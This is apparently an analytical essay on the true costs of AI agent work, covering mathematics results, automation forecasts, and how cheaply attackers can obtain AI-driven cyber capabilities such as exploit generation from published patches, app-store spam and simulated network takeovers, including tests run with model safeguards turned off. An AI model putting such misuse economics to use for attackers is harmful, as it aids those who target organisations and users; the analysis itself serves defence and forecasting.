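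Binder assumes that solving a problem takes a person about as much work as one research paper, estimated at 0.37 years of full-time research. With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is 740 hours, or $74,000 at $100 an hour, about 670 times the AI's mean cost of $110. If the AI's answer must include a Lean proof, the mean cost rises to $1,050 and the ratio falls to about 70, although the $110 and $1,050 means come from different sets of problems.

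Mathematics does not seem to take unusually little compute. Binder earlier found that when AI can do a task, it typically uses about 3 × 10¹² operations for each second a person would need. If a person would need 740 working hours to solve one of the nine problems, the AI used about 10¹³ operations for each of those seconds, roughly three times as many.

Binder's computing figures are highly uncertain, but OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 offer a rough check. According to the announcement, as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the tokens for "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. If that is the total for all ten, the average is $200, which is close to Binder's $110 given that the $200 is a list price. If the results instead cost up to $2,000 each, Binder's figure could be much too low.

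The human figure is no more certain. Binder describes one paper's worth of work as a rough lower bound, since famous problems have taken individuals many years. But he adds that the right idea can produce a counterexample quickly. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the time people need is not a good measure of difficulty. He said the best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a professional mathematician might take longer on many of them.

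Converting papers into working time can also inflate the human cost. In *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort*, Green (2026) supervised AI models that estimated how many researcher-years had gone into attacking various encryption methods, based on what share of each researcher's publications were on the topic. The analysis warns that such estimates may substantially overstate the time people spent. If Binder's 0.37 years were four times too high, the human cost would be $18,500, which is still about 170 times $110. An error of that size would matter far more once the AI's other costs are included.

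### Adding the failed attempts

Binder's comparison covers only successful attempts, for both the AI and humans. The next table adds the missing costs to the AI's total one at a time. The third row uses the list price, which for the Navier–Stokes output was about 2.4 times Binder's computing cost. The fourth row adds an assumed 20 hours of human work per solution for choosing the problem, checking the formal statement and searching the literature. The last row replaces the computing cost with the $44,000 per resolved conjecture that Adamczewski and Bloom paid for all their attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which had to write its proofs in Lean.

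| What the AI figure includes | AI cost per solution | Human cost of $74,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the successful solution | $110 | 670 |
| Computing for a Lean proof as well | $1,050 | 70 |
| The same at list price | $2,500 | 30 |
| 20 hours of human work as well | $4,500 | 16 |
| All failed attempts as well | $46,000 | 1.6 |

The AI's advantage nearly disappears in the last row, but only because that row includes the AI's failures and not the mathematicians'. Adamczewski and Bloom chose conjectures that were still open, so any mathematician who had tried to settle one had failed. If one in ten serious human attempts succeeded, the human cost would be $740,000 per solution, about 16 times the AI's cost. Nobody knows the true rate, and even failed attempts can produce useful mathematics.

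The comparison also applies only to problems that the AI can solve. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, so the other 63 have no AI cost per solution yet to compare with the cost of a mathematician's work.

### When the omitted costs reverse the comparison

All these cases fit one inequality. Let F be the fixed cost of the scaffold and N the number of accepted results that share it. Each attempt by an agent costs r in tokens and takes t hours of human supervision and checking, and a share p of attempts succeeds. A person's attempt takes T hours, including the manager's and reviewer's time, and a share q succeeds. If an hour costs w, the agent is cheaper when:

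F / N + (r + w × t) / p < w × T / q

If many results share the scaffold and tokens cost very little, this reduces to t / p < T / q. The agent is then cheaper only if it requires fewer human hours per accepted result than a person working alone would, regardless of the wage or further cuts in token prices.

Small tasks are therefore the easiest to misjudge. If a programmer can make a change in 10 minutes but needs 12 to explain it to an agent and check the result, the agent costs more even if its tokens are free. The same thing happens with larger tasks when most of the agent's answers are wrong and only experts can tell. For Google DeepMind's Aletheia, grading the answers that passed its own check cost $42,400, or $10,600 for each of its four minor new results. If a specialist could have produced a result that small in two weeks for $8,000, using people would have been cheaper even without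 counting the cost of tokens.

AI stays cheaper on work that would take a person months, provided that good tests already exist or many people can share the cost of writing them. Cloudflare's vinext is an example. Suppose that Faulkner's week cost $4,000, that writing the inherited tests from scratch would cost $50,000, and that a security review with repairs would cost $20,000. With the $1,100 in tokens, the full cost is about $75,000. A programmer who wrote 500 lines a day, which is fast for finished software, would need 134 days to write vinext's 67,000 lines, at a cost of $107,000. The same tests and security review would bring the human version to $177,000. The AI version costs less than half as much, even though its full cost is nearly 70 times the $1,100 headline cost.

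The cost comparison for Navier–Stokes depends almost entirely on which failed attempts are counted. At $100 an hour, Binder's $2.7 million would pay for 13.5 years of a mathematician's time, nearly twice the seven years that Wiles spent on Fermat's last theorem. The $15 million, at list price, for all the problems OpenAI tried would pay for 75 years. No university could have hired a mathematician who was certain to solve Navier–Stokes in seven years, though such a person would have been far cheaper. The years that other mathematicians spent on the problem without solving it may well add up to more than 75.

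## What misjudged costs do to forecasts of automation

Many forecasts of automation assume that AI takes over a task once it can do the task well enough for less than a person costs. The inequality at the end of the last section applies this assumption on a single date. Forecasters also estimate how fast costs will fall, and from that work out when the agent will become cheaper. If they start from a headline cost, the date they get will be too early. The size of the error depends more on how fast the omitted costs fall than on how large they are.

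### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought*, a study of how quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise it in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. For various dates over three years, the study identified the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The price of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 7.9% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), a fall of about 13-fold.

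The rate varies around that average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. When models first reach a level of performance, the price of that performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

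The most striking example comes from the early phase, when prices fall fast. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, and anyone who treated this rate as typical would greatly overestimate how fast prices will fall. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

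The study counts only the cost of computing, and only for questions with known answers, where checking costs almost nothing. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader, commenting as Mira, expects the full cost of open-ended work, including checking and human approval, to fall much more slowly.

Another reader, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. A constant subsidy would not change how fast prices fall, so subsidies could contribute only if they kept growing. If prices had started equal to costs, then fallen 13-fold a year while costs fell only fivefold, companies would be charging about 6% of their computing costs after three years. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent 67 cents on computing for its models per dollar of revenue in late 2025. Subsidies may explain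 some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

### How far a cost error moves the date

Let C be a forecaster's estimate of what an agent's work costs today and W what a person's costs. If the agent's cost falls g-fold a year, it will be C / gᵗ after t years. It reaches W when gᵗ = C / W, which gives:

t = ln(C / W) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the true cost today is k times the estimate, C becomes k × C and the agent takes longer to reach W. The difference between the two dates is:

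delay = ln k / ln g

If a person does a task for $1,000, an agent seems to do it for $2,000, and the agent's cost falls 13-fold a year, the agent should become cheaper than the person in ln 2 / ln 13 = 0.27 years, or about three months. If the agent's full cost is really $20,000, this takes 1.17 years, so the tenfold error makes the forecast 0.9 years too early.

The next table gives the delay in years for three of the rates that Roodman and Bye report.

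| Fall in cost per year | True cost is 2 times the estimate | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (new ability) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 13-fold (average) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

If costs fall at the average rate, finding that a showcase left out 99% of its cost delays the forecast by less than two years. The practical delay can be even shorter. If an agent that seemed to cost $100 really costs $1,000, the same as a person, the correction adds 0.9 years to the forecast, but that time has already passed.

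However, the formula assumes that the omitted costs fall as fast as the rest. That is reasonable for failed attempts and dry runs, whose cost is mostly tokens. But the cost of scaffolds, supervision and checking is mostly human time, which does not get 13 times cheaper in a year.

### When part of the cost is human time

A project might need $1,000 of computing and $2,000 of human time. If both costs fell 13-fold each year, the project would cost $231 after one year. If only the computing cost fell at that rate, the total would be $2,077 after one year and $2,006 after two, and it would barely fall after that.

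The hours of human work may also fall as agents need less supervision and their work needs less repair. The table shows the total cost under different assumptions about the human share, assuming throughout that computing becomes 13 times cheaper each year. The last column shows when the agent becomes cheaper than a person who does the same work for $1,000.

| Human part | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below $1,000 |
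|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $2,077 | $2,006 | $2,000 | Never |
| Falls 25% a year | $1,577 | $1,131 | $844 | After 2.4 years |
| Halves each year | $1,077 | $506 | $250 | After 1.1 years |
| Falls 75% a year | $577 | $131 | $32 | After 0.65 years |
| Falls 13-fold a year | $231 | $18 | $1 | After 0.43 years |

A forecaster who saw only the $1,000 computing cost would conclude that the agent had already reached cost parity. The true cost is $3,000 in every row, but the effect on the forecast varies. At one extreme, the agent reaches parity five months later than the forecaster thought, and at the other it never does.

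A project that costs more today can be the first that agents take over. If it needed $10,000 of computing and no human time, its cost would fall below $1,000 in 0.9 years. The $3,000 project would take longer unless its human part fell by more than half each year. Knowing how a full cost divides between tokens and hours is therefore more useful for forecasting than knowing the precise total. Catalini and colleagues expect automation to be cheap and checking to stay expensive, and the first row is the extreme version of this.

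### How fast the human part is shrinking

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers give a rough idea of how often agents need human help. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, groups the tasks that researchers give to agents by how long a person would need to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A November report with the same title estimates the share of tasks that agents completed without help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks.

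Those figures give a crude estimate of how fast the human part is falling. The share of shorter tasks that agents did not complete unaided fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, or 46% a year. For longer tasks it fell from 87% to 65%, or 39% a year. If each task that agents don't complete unaided still takes a person as much time as before, human time is falling a little more slowly than in the row of the table where it halves each year.

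The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well. But people may also need less time to rescue a task now than they did in March. Even when an agent succeeds unaided, someone has to spend time describing the task and checking the result.

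A hypothetical example shows how much the success rate matters compared with the price of tokens. Suppose a researcher can do a task in three hours, at $100 an hour, or hand it to an agent. Each attempt costs $20 in tokens, plus $50 for the half hour the researcher spends describing the task and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task, which costs another $300.

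March: $20 + $50 + 0.77 × $300 = $301

October: $20 + $50 + 0.54 × $300 = $232

In March, delegating a task to an agent would have saved nothing. By October it would have saved $68, almost entirely because agents succeeded more often. Free tokens would have saved only another $20.

OpenAI's averages also combine very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model for its users). With the invented costs above, delegating the monitoring would cut the cost of a $300 task to $133, while delegating the inference code would cut it only to $295. A single forecast for "AI research" would obscure that automating the monitoring saves a lot of money while automating the inference code saves very little.

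OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that agents can speed up tenfold and 10 hours on work they can't help with, the same output now takes 3 + 10 = 13 hours, so the researcher gets about three times as much done. With infinitely fast agents, it would be only four times as much. The shadow evaluations are one sign of which work might be left over, since the agents there did all the engineering but still produced papers that the experts rejected.

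### Cheaper results and larger bills

Lower prices for AI inference do not necessarily reduce the total bill. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a disagreement on this point between the philosopher Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. Ord argues that recent training improves models mainly by making them think longer and take more steps, which adds a cost every time a model is used, whereas the training is paid for once. Denain replied with data from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the article puts the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year.

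Both can be right because they concern different tasks. Denain's trend applies to a result that models can already achieve, while Ord's argument concerns the hardest work that models can do at any given time, which keeps changing. A forecaster should use Denain's trend to estimate when agents will translate software libraries cheaply, but not to estimate the budget of a laboratory that always gives its newest model the hardest problems it can manage.

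Spending at OpenAI has followed Ord's pattern. A chart Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily use of agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. These are list prices, so OpenAI's own cost is lower. Still, $2,400 would pay a senior researcher for an eight-hour day at $300 an hour, the higher wage used earlier. An analyst who assumed that tokens would soon be a negligible part of the cost would have been badly wrong about these researchers.

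It is less clear whether the agents are worth that much. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. By that estimate, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. If each of the six used $2,400 of tokens a day at list price, the tokens would cost $14,400 a day, more than the $9,600 a day that the other four people would cost at $300 an hour.

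On those numbers, the agents cost more than they save. They would save more than they cost if a researcher costs OpenAI more than $450 an hour, or if OpenAI pays less than two-thirds of the list price for computing. Both are quite likely at a leading AI company, but an outside firm that pays list price and ordinary wages could easily lose money working this way. The survey question was hypothetical, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

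Higher usage also doesn't mean that agents have replaced an equal amount of human work. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day in October, and notes that running time alone is a poor measure of output quality. Some of the extra work may be of little value, as METR's survey of technical workers suggested.

### Mistakes that make automation look further off

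A full account of costs can also mislead forecasters if they treat the cost of a first project as permanent. The first breathing app in the last section cost $2,350. Someone who assumed that every later one would cost the same would expect agents to need years of progress to become cheaper than a person working alone, but they would already be cheaper from the second app onward.

Old figures have a similar effect. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a token bill from 18 months ago is about 47 times what the same result costs now. Lebar's cost per serious compiler bug fell to perhaps a fifth in a day or so, a drop that would take more than seven months at the average rate. If research mathematics got cheaper as fast as benchmark questions do, the output tokens for all the Millennium problems OpenAI tried would fall from a list price of $15 million to $1.2 million in a year and $89,000 in two. Nobody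 has shown that it does, but assuming the price will stay at $15 million is surely worse.

The two kinds of error can cancel out. This could happen with the project that used $1,000 of computing and $2,000 of human time, if the human part halves each year. A forecaster who leaves out the human time and also ignores falling computing prices would predict a cost of $1,000 next year, which is close to the true figure of $1,077. A year later the project would cost $506, and the same forecast of $1,000 would be about twice the true cost.

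Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did too, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

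Adding omitted costs to a forecast of automation makes its predicted date later, which makes the forecast worse if it already assumed too little progress. But Todd's examples do not test the cost rule directly. A computer can check answers on the FrontierMath benchmark, so little human time is involved, and revenue measures what customers pay, which can rise without agents replacing anyone.

The record is also less one-sided than Todd's title suggests. Median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed, though they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says she predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A new model soon reached about 12 hours, and her forecast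 began to look too low. METR's latest figure for public models is up to 27 hours. METR has changed its tasks since, so the comparison is rough, but her original forecast no longer looks badly wrong.

### What METR's November reports add

That 27-hour figure is a time horizon, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons do not take price into account, though people often read them as forecasts of automation.

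A 27-hour task costs $2,700 if an expert does it at $100 an hour. If an agent succeeds half the time, a buyer needs two attempts per success on average, so the agent is cheaper only if each attempt and its checking cost less than $1,350 together. Four hours of expert checking would leave $950 for tokens. If an expert needs 14 hours to tell whether the result is right, checking alone costs $1,400, and the agent is more expensive even if tokens are free.

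METR took the 27 hours from tasks with checkable answers, where the first case is more likely. It also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work like this, agents succeed less often and a person has to read every result to tell whether they succeeded, so both parts of the rule count against them.

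Time horizons also show why a constant error can do little damage to a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error moves the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months. An error in the doubling time has a smaller effect at first, but the effect grows with the length of the forecast. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had recruited more skilled people to be timed on the harder tasks.

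METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used internal company data to examine whether the trends are speeding up. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

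If prices for a given result also started falling twice as fast, they would fall 169-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and every delay the formula gives would halve. A tenfold cost error would then move a forecast by five months. Roodman and Bye's average already includes some of the recent acceleration, so the real change would probably be smaller.

A cost that falls slowly could still limit faster progress on models. In AI research, that cost might be human judgement or the computing needed for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no such bottleneck is visible yet. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since extra research labour has evidently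 helped without a matching increase in computing. But Davidson still considers it plausible that computing will become the limit later. As in the mixed-cost table, the cost that falls slowly would have little effect at first but would later determine the outcome.

### Cheap enough, but not yet in use

The cost rule gives the date when automation becomes profitable, and firms may take much longer to act on it. Adoption has been fast inside OpenAI, which reports that its median use of agents rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. But across the US, only a quarter of businesses use AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

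These surveys are too coarse to refute the rule, because they count a business that uses AI for one email the same as one that has automated a department. But they suggest that a forecast based on marginal costs will be too early for most firms. Fixed costs are one likely reason. Suppose that setting up agents for a task costs $8,000 and then saves $50 each time the task is done. A company that does the task 6,000 times a year recovers the setup cost in ten days, while one that does it 60 times a year needs almost three years.

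Falling costs can even give the smaller company a reason to wait. If set-up will cost $4,000 next year instead of $8,000 now, waiting cuts that cost by $4,000 but gives up $3,000 in savings from using the agent. So the company does better by leaving the work to its staff for another year, even though an agent could already do each task for less.

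## What misjudged costs do to forecasts of how dangerous capabilities spread

When a leading laboratory's agents can do something people could misuse, such as finding security flaws, defenders need to know how soon people with less money and skill will be able to do the same. That depends mainly on whether they can afford the result, can get a capable enough model, and know what to do with it. The last section's cost rule, that a firm adopts an agent when it is cheaper than an employee, doesn't answer the question, because a criminal who can't program has no employee to compare the agent with, and a government may pay far above the market price for a result it wants.

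### Which costs a later actor can avoid

The scaffold is often the easiest cost to avoid. If its makers publish it, anyone can copy it and pay only to adapt it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are already doing this with agent software that was meant for testing defences, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models, so some attackers may pay less than list price for their tokens.

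Some kinds of misuse also need little checking. Suppose an agent succeeds in one attempt out of 100, at 50 cents an attempt. A firm that spends $25 checking each result pays $2,550 per success, while a spammer who can ignore the failures pays $50. An agent that is far too unreliable for business can therefore be good enough for spam. It would be much less useful to a spy, since one clumsy attempt can alert the target.

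Expert direction is harder to avoid. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, attributes the growing risk to AI tools used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". But the skill they need may be falling. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in October 2025 that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity. Anthropic has since reported that a shortage of experts no longer does much to slow the work of turning a published security fix into an attack on systems that haven't installed it. Anthropic's own researchers ran the tests behind this finding, so the results don't show how a novice would fare.

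Money alone may not buy access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. In the tests, Anthropic's public models could do some of the same work, but they succeeded less often and only with their safeguards turned off.

### The spammer's thousand apps

The App Store experiment shows that the effort needed for a first success can be a poor measure of a threat. Kapoor and colleagues concede that eight hours of set-up might put off some users, but a spammer would do it only once and could then submit thousands of apps.

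In the earlier account, the first app cost $2,350 and each later one cost $102 if nobody tested it. Someone who multiplied the first figure by 1,000 would conclude that a thousand apps cost $2.35 million. A spammer would pay $900 for set-up and dry runs and $102,000 for the apps, or about $103,000, which is 23 times less.

About $17,000 of that pays for the ten minutes of human time that each app needs for logins and approvals. The spammer has to pay this for every app, but it is a weak barrier, since the 167 hours of work would cost only about $830 if the spammer hired people at $5 an hour.

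Apple could raise the cost more effectively by charging for each submission. A $100 fee per app would nearly double the spammer's bill, while a one-off $100 account fee would add only ten cents per app. An honest developer with one app would pay $100 either way. These sums again assume that one account is enough and that Apple approves every app.

The experiment showed what a spammer could afford to do, but it didn't show that spammers were already doing it. When Kapoor and colleagues published the experiment, there was some evidence that coding agents had lengthened Apple's review times, but the number of new apps was still well below its 2016 peak.

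### Leaders first, others later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing for training. Over time, cheaper chips and better algorithms increase the performance that each dollar buys. This has an access effect, as more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, as the same budget buys a better model.

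The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion today to train a model with some dangerous capability, and the cost of that training falls at the same rate. A company with $50 million could afford it after 2.3 years, and a group with $1 million after 5.2 years. But by the time the company catches up, $1 billion will buy the laboratory training that would cost $20 billion today. The laboratory will probably have found new capabilities by then, some of which may also be dangerous.

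The largest developers' lead can grow if they keep raising their spending or keep their best algorithms secret. It shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, because extra money then buys little improvement and everyone else can catch up.

Pilz and colleagues see the lead as an opportunity for defence, since the best models can find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Once performance reaches a ceiling, defenders lose that advantage, though those with more computing power can still run more copies of a model. The outcome then depends largely on whether the capability favours attack or defence. They suggest that biotechnology may strongly favour attack.

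These waits of several years apply only to people who train their own models. Pilz and colleagues note that developers can end the wait at once by releasing a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and run or modify it, and the developer can't take it back.

### How far open-weight models trail

Recent measurements put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the comparison in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on simulated attacks with many steps. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

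Other evaluators get similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's security skills matched those of a closed model released four months earlier. A summary of another study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives a lag of 5.7 months for an earlier model in the series. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. In May, Epoch AI had measured an average lag of four months for AI capabilities in general.

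The lag between open-weight and closed models could grow again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had seen. AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Open-weight models can also lower the price. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices and leave out the harder tasks on which the cheaper model sometimes failed. On the simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that hadn't been among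 the leaders.

Running a model privately is getting easier too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Nobody can monitor or ban someone running a model at home the way a provider can with users of a closed model.

### How a showcase's cost misleads in both directions

Readers who mistake a low headline cost for an attacker's cost will overestimate the present danger. For example, Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in a run that cost $50, but an attacker who didn't know in advance which run would succeed would have needed something like the whole $20,000 search, access to a restricted model, and enough skill to recognise and use the result.

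The opposite mistake is to treat a high full cost as a lasting barrier. Suppose that a result costs C today, almost all of it computing, and that an actor has a budget of B. If the cost falls g-fold a year, the actor can afford the result after ln(C / B) / ln g years, or immediately if B is already larger than C. The actor also has to wait L years for a suitable model to become available. Both conditions must hold, so:

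wait = the larger of L and ln(C / B) / ln g

The table assumes a lag of six months and uses the average 13-fold annual fall from Epoch AI's price study.

| Actor's budget | Wait if the result costs $20,000 today | Wait if it costs $200,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6 months | 6 months |
| $10,000 | 6 months | 14 months |
| $1,000 | 14 months | 25 months |
| $100 | 25 months | 36 months |

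A tenfold error in the cost does not change the date for the actor with $100,000, because access to the model determines the wait. The same error moves the date by 11 months for the two smallest budgets. A forecaster who worries mainly about governments and large criminal groups should therefore put more effort into measuring the lag than into refining the cost. The cost matters more for forecasts about individuals.

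The table probably makes the spread look too regular, because a cheap open-weight model can suddenly cut the price of a particular task. The table also covers only computing costs, so a project that needs a specialist could stay out of reach for much longer than it shows.

Tests on published security fixes show how quickly restricted access can stop containing a dangerous capability. News outlets had reported Anthropic's tests by early June 2026, and The Decoder quotes the company's estimate that one person working alone could turn a month's worth of fixes into working attacks for a few thousand dollars. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done similar work for about $1,000 per attack. The two tests used different fixes, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Still, the second report came within five months of the first, so a forecast that restricted access would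 prevent such work for years would have been wrong.

### Are attackers using it?

A capability can be cheap and available without many criminals using it. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in September 2026 that most attackers had not adopted generative AI. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins points out that criminals automated much of their work long ago and can buy nearly everything else as a service, usually for less than building it with AI would cost. They already succeed often enough to have little reason to change.

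Hutchins supports this with a cost estimate. In an AISI test, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the network had no active defenders. At the model's list prices, Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Hutchins writes that a criminal could hire several people for that money.

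This estimate is probably too high because it is based on the full input or output rate for every token. AISI reports that a run of the same size with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, presumably because most of the tokens were repeated input, which is billed at a discount. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so a similar run would cost about $425, and a success about $1,400. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. On these figures the agent is slightly cheaper than the expert, though criminals may pay lower wages and a defended network would be harder for both.

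Official reports since September describe more use of AI than Hutchins saw. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. It attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available agent software combined with cheap open-weight models. Martin adds that one such tool was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by criminals and state-sponsored groups. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports a similar warning from the EU. Even earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic reported stopping someone who had used Claude to automate an entire attack, from breaking in to writing the extortion emails.

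Hutchins and the NCSC could both be right. Hutchins wrote before most of the rise that the NCSC describes, and a steep rise can start from a very low level. If AI-assisted attacks rose from 1% to 5% of the total, officials would see five times as many, but 95% of attacks would still not involve AI. The NCSC also agrees with Hutchins that the agents exploit old weaknesses and give attackers no new capability.

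None of these reports gives the share of attacks that use AI, and selection bias affects all of them. The NCSC finds that current agent software is noisy and easy to detect, so officials may notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones. Hutchins argues that security companies and the press publicise anything involving AI and ignore ordinary fraud. But an attacker who uses a model only to write code may leave no sign of it. The evidence is enough to show that attackers are interested in AI, but too weak to estimate how fast they are adopting it.

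### What defenders pay

AI also finds flaws for defenders, who then have to sort the reports, fix the real flaws and install the fixes. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* argues that finding flaws was never going to be the hard part. Installing an existing fix can be slow. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test a fix first to make sure it won't crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

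Suppose an agent finds a flaw for $500, the software's developer spends 12 hours assessing and fixing it, and a thousand organisations each spend three hours testing and installing the fix. At $100 an hour, the total is $500 + $1,200 + $300,000 = $301,700, so making the search free would save less than 0.2%. If the developer puts 50 fixes into one update that takes no longer to install, installation falls to $6,000 per flaw, which is still by far the largest cost. An attacker pays none of the installation cost and needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the update.

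The lag of open-weight models gives defenders a head start, but only those who install fixes before it ends are protected in time. If the lag is six months and the developer needs two months to find and fix a flaw, a company that installs the fix within a month has three months to spare, while a hospital that takes eight months to install it is exposed for four. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly compares a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, with a hospital, which can't. It also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, so the spread of open-weight models helps some defenders too.

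Faster detection helps little if the response is slow. Hutchins cites data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer or account they had compromised. Many organisations take days to respond to an alert. Hutchins therefore recommends limiting what each account can do and using software to isolate compromised computers automatically. Much of the cost of these measures is fixed, and they help against every later attack. Having people investigate each alert is a marginal cost, so the total grows with the number of attacks. The NCSC says that good basic practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

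### What evaluators should report

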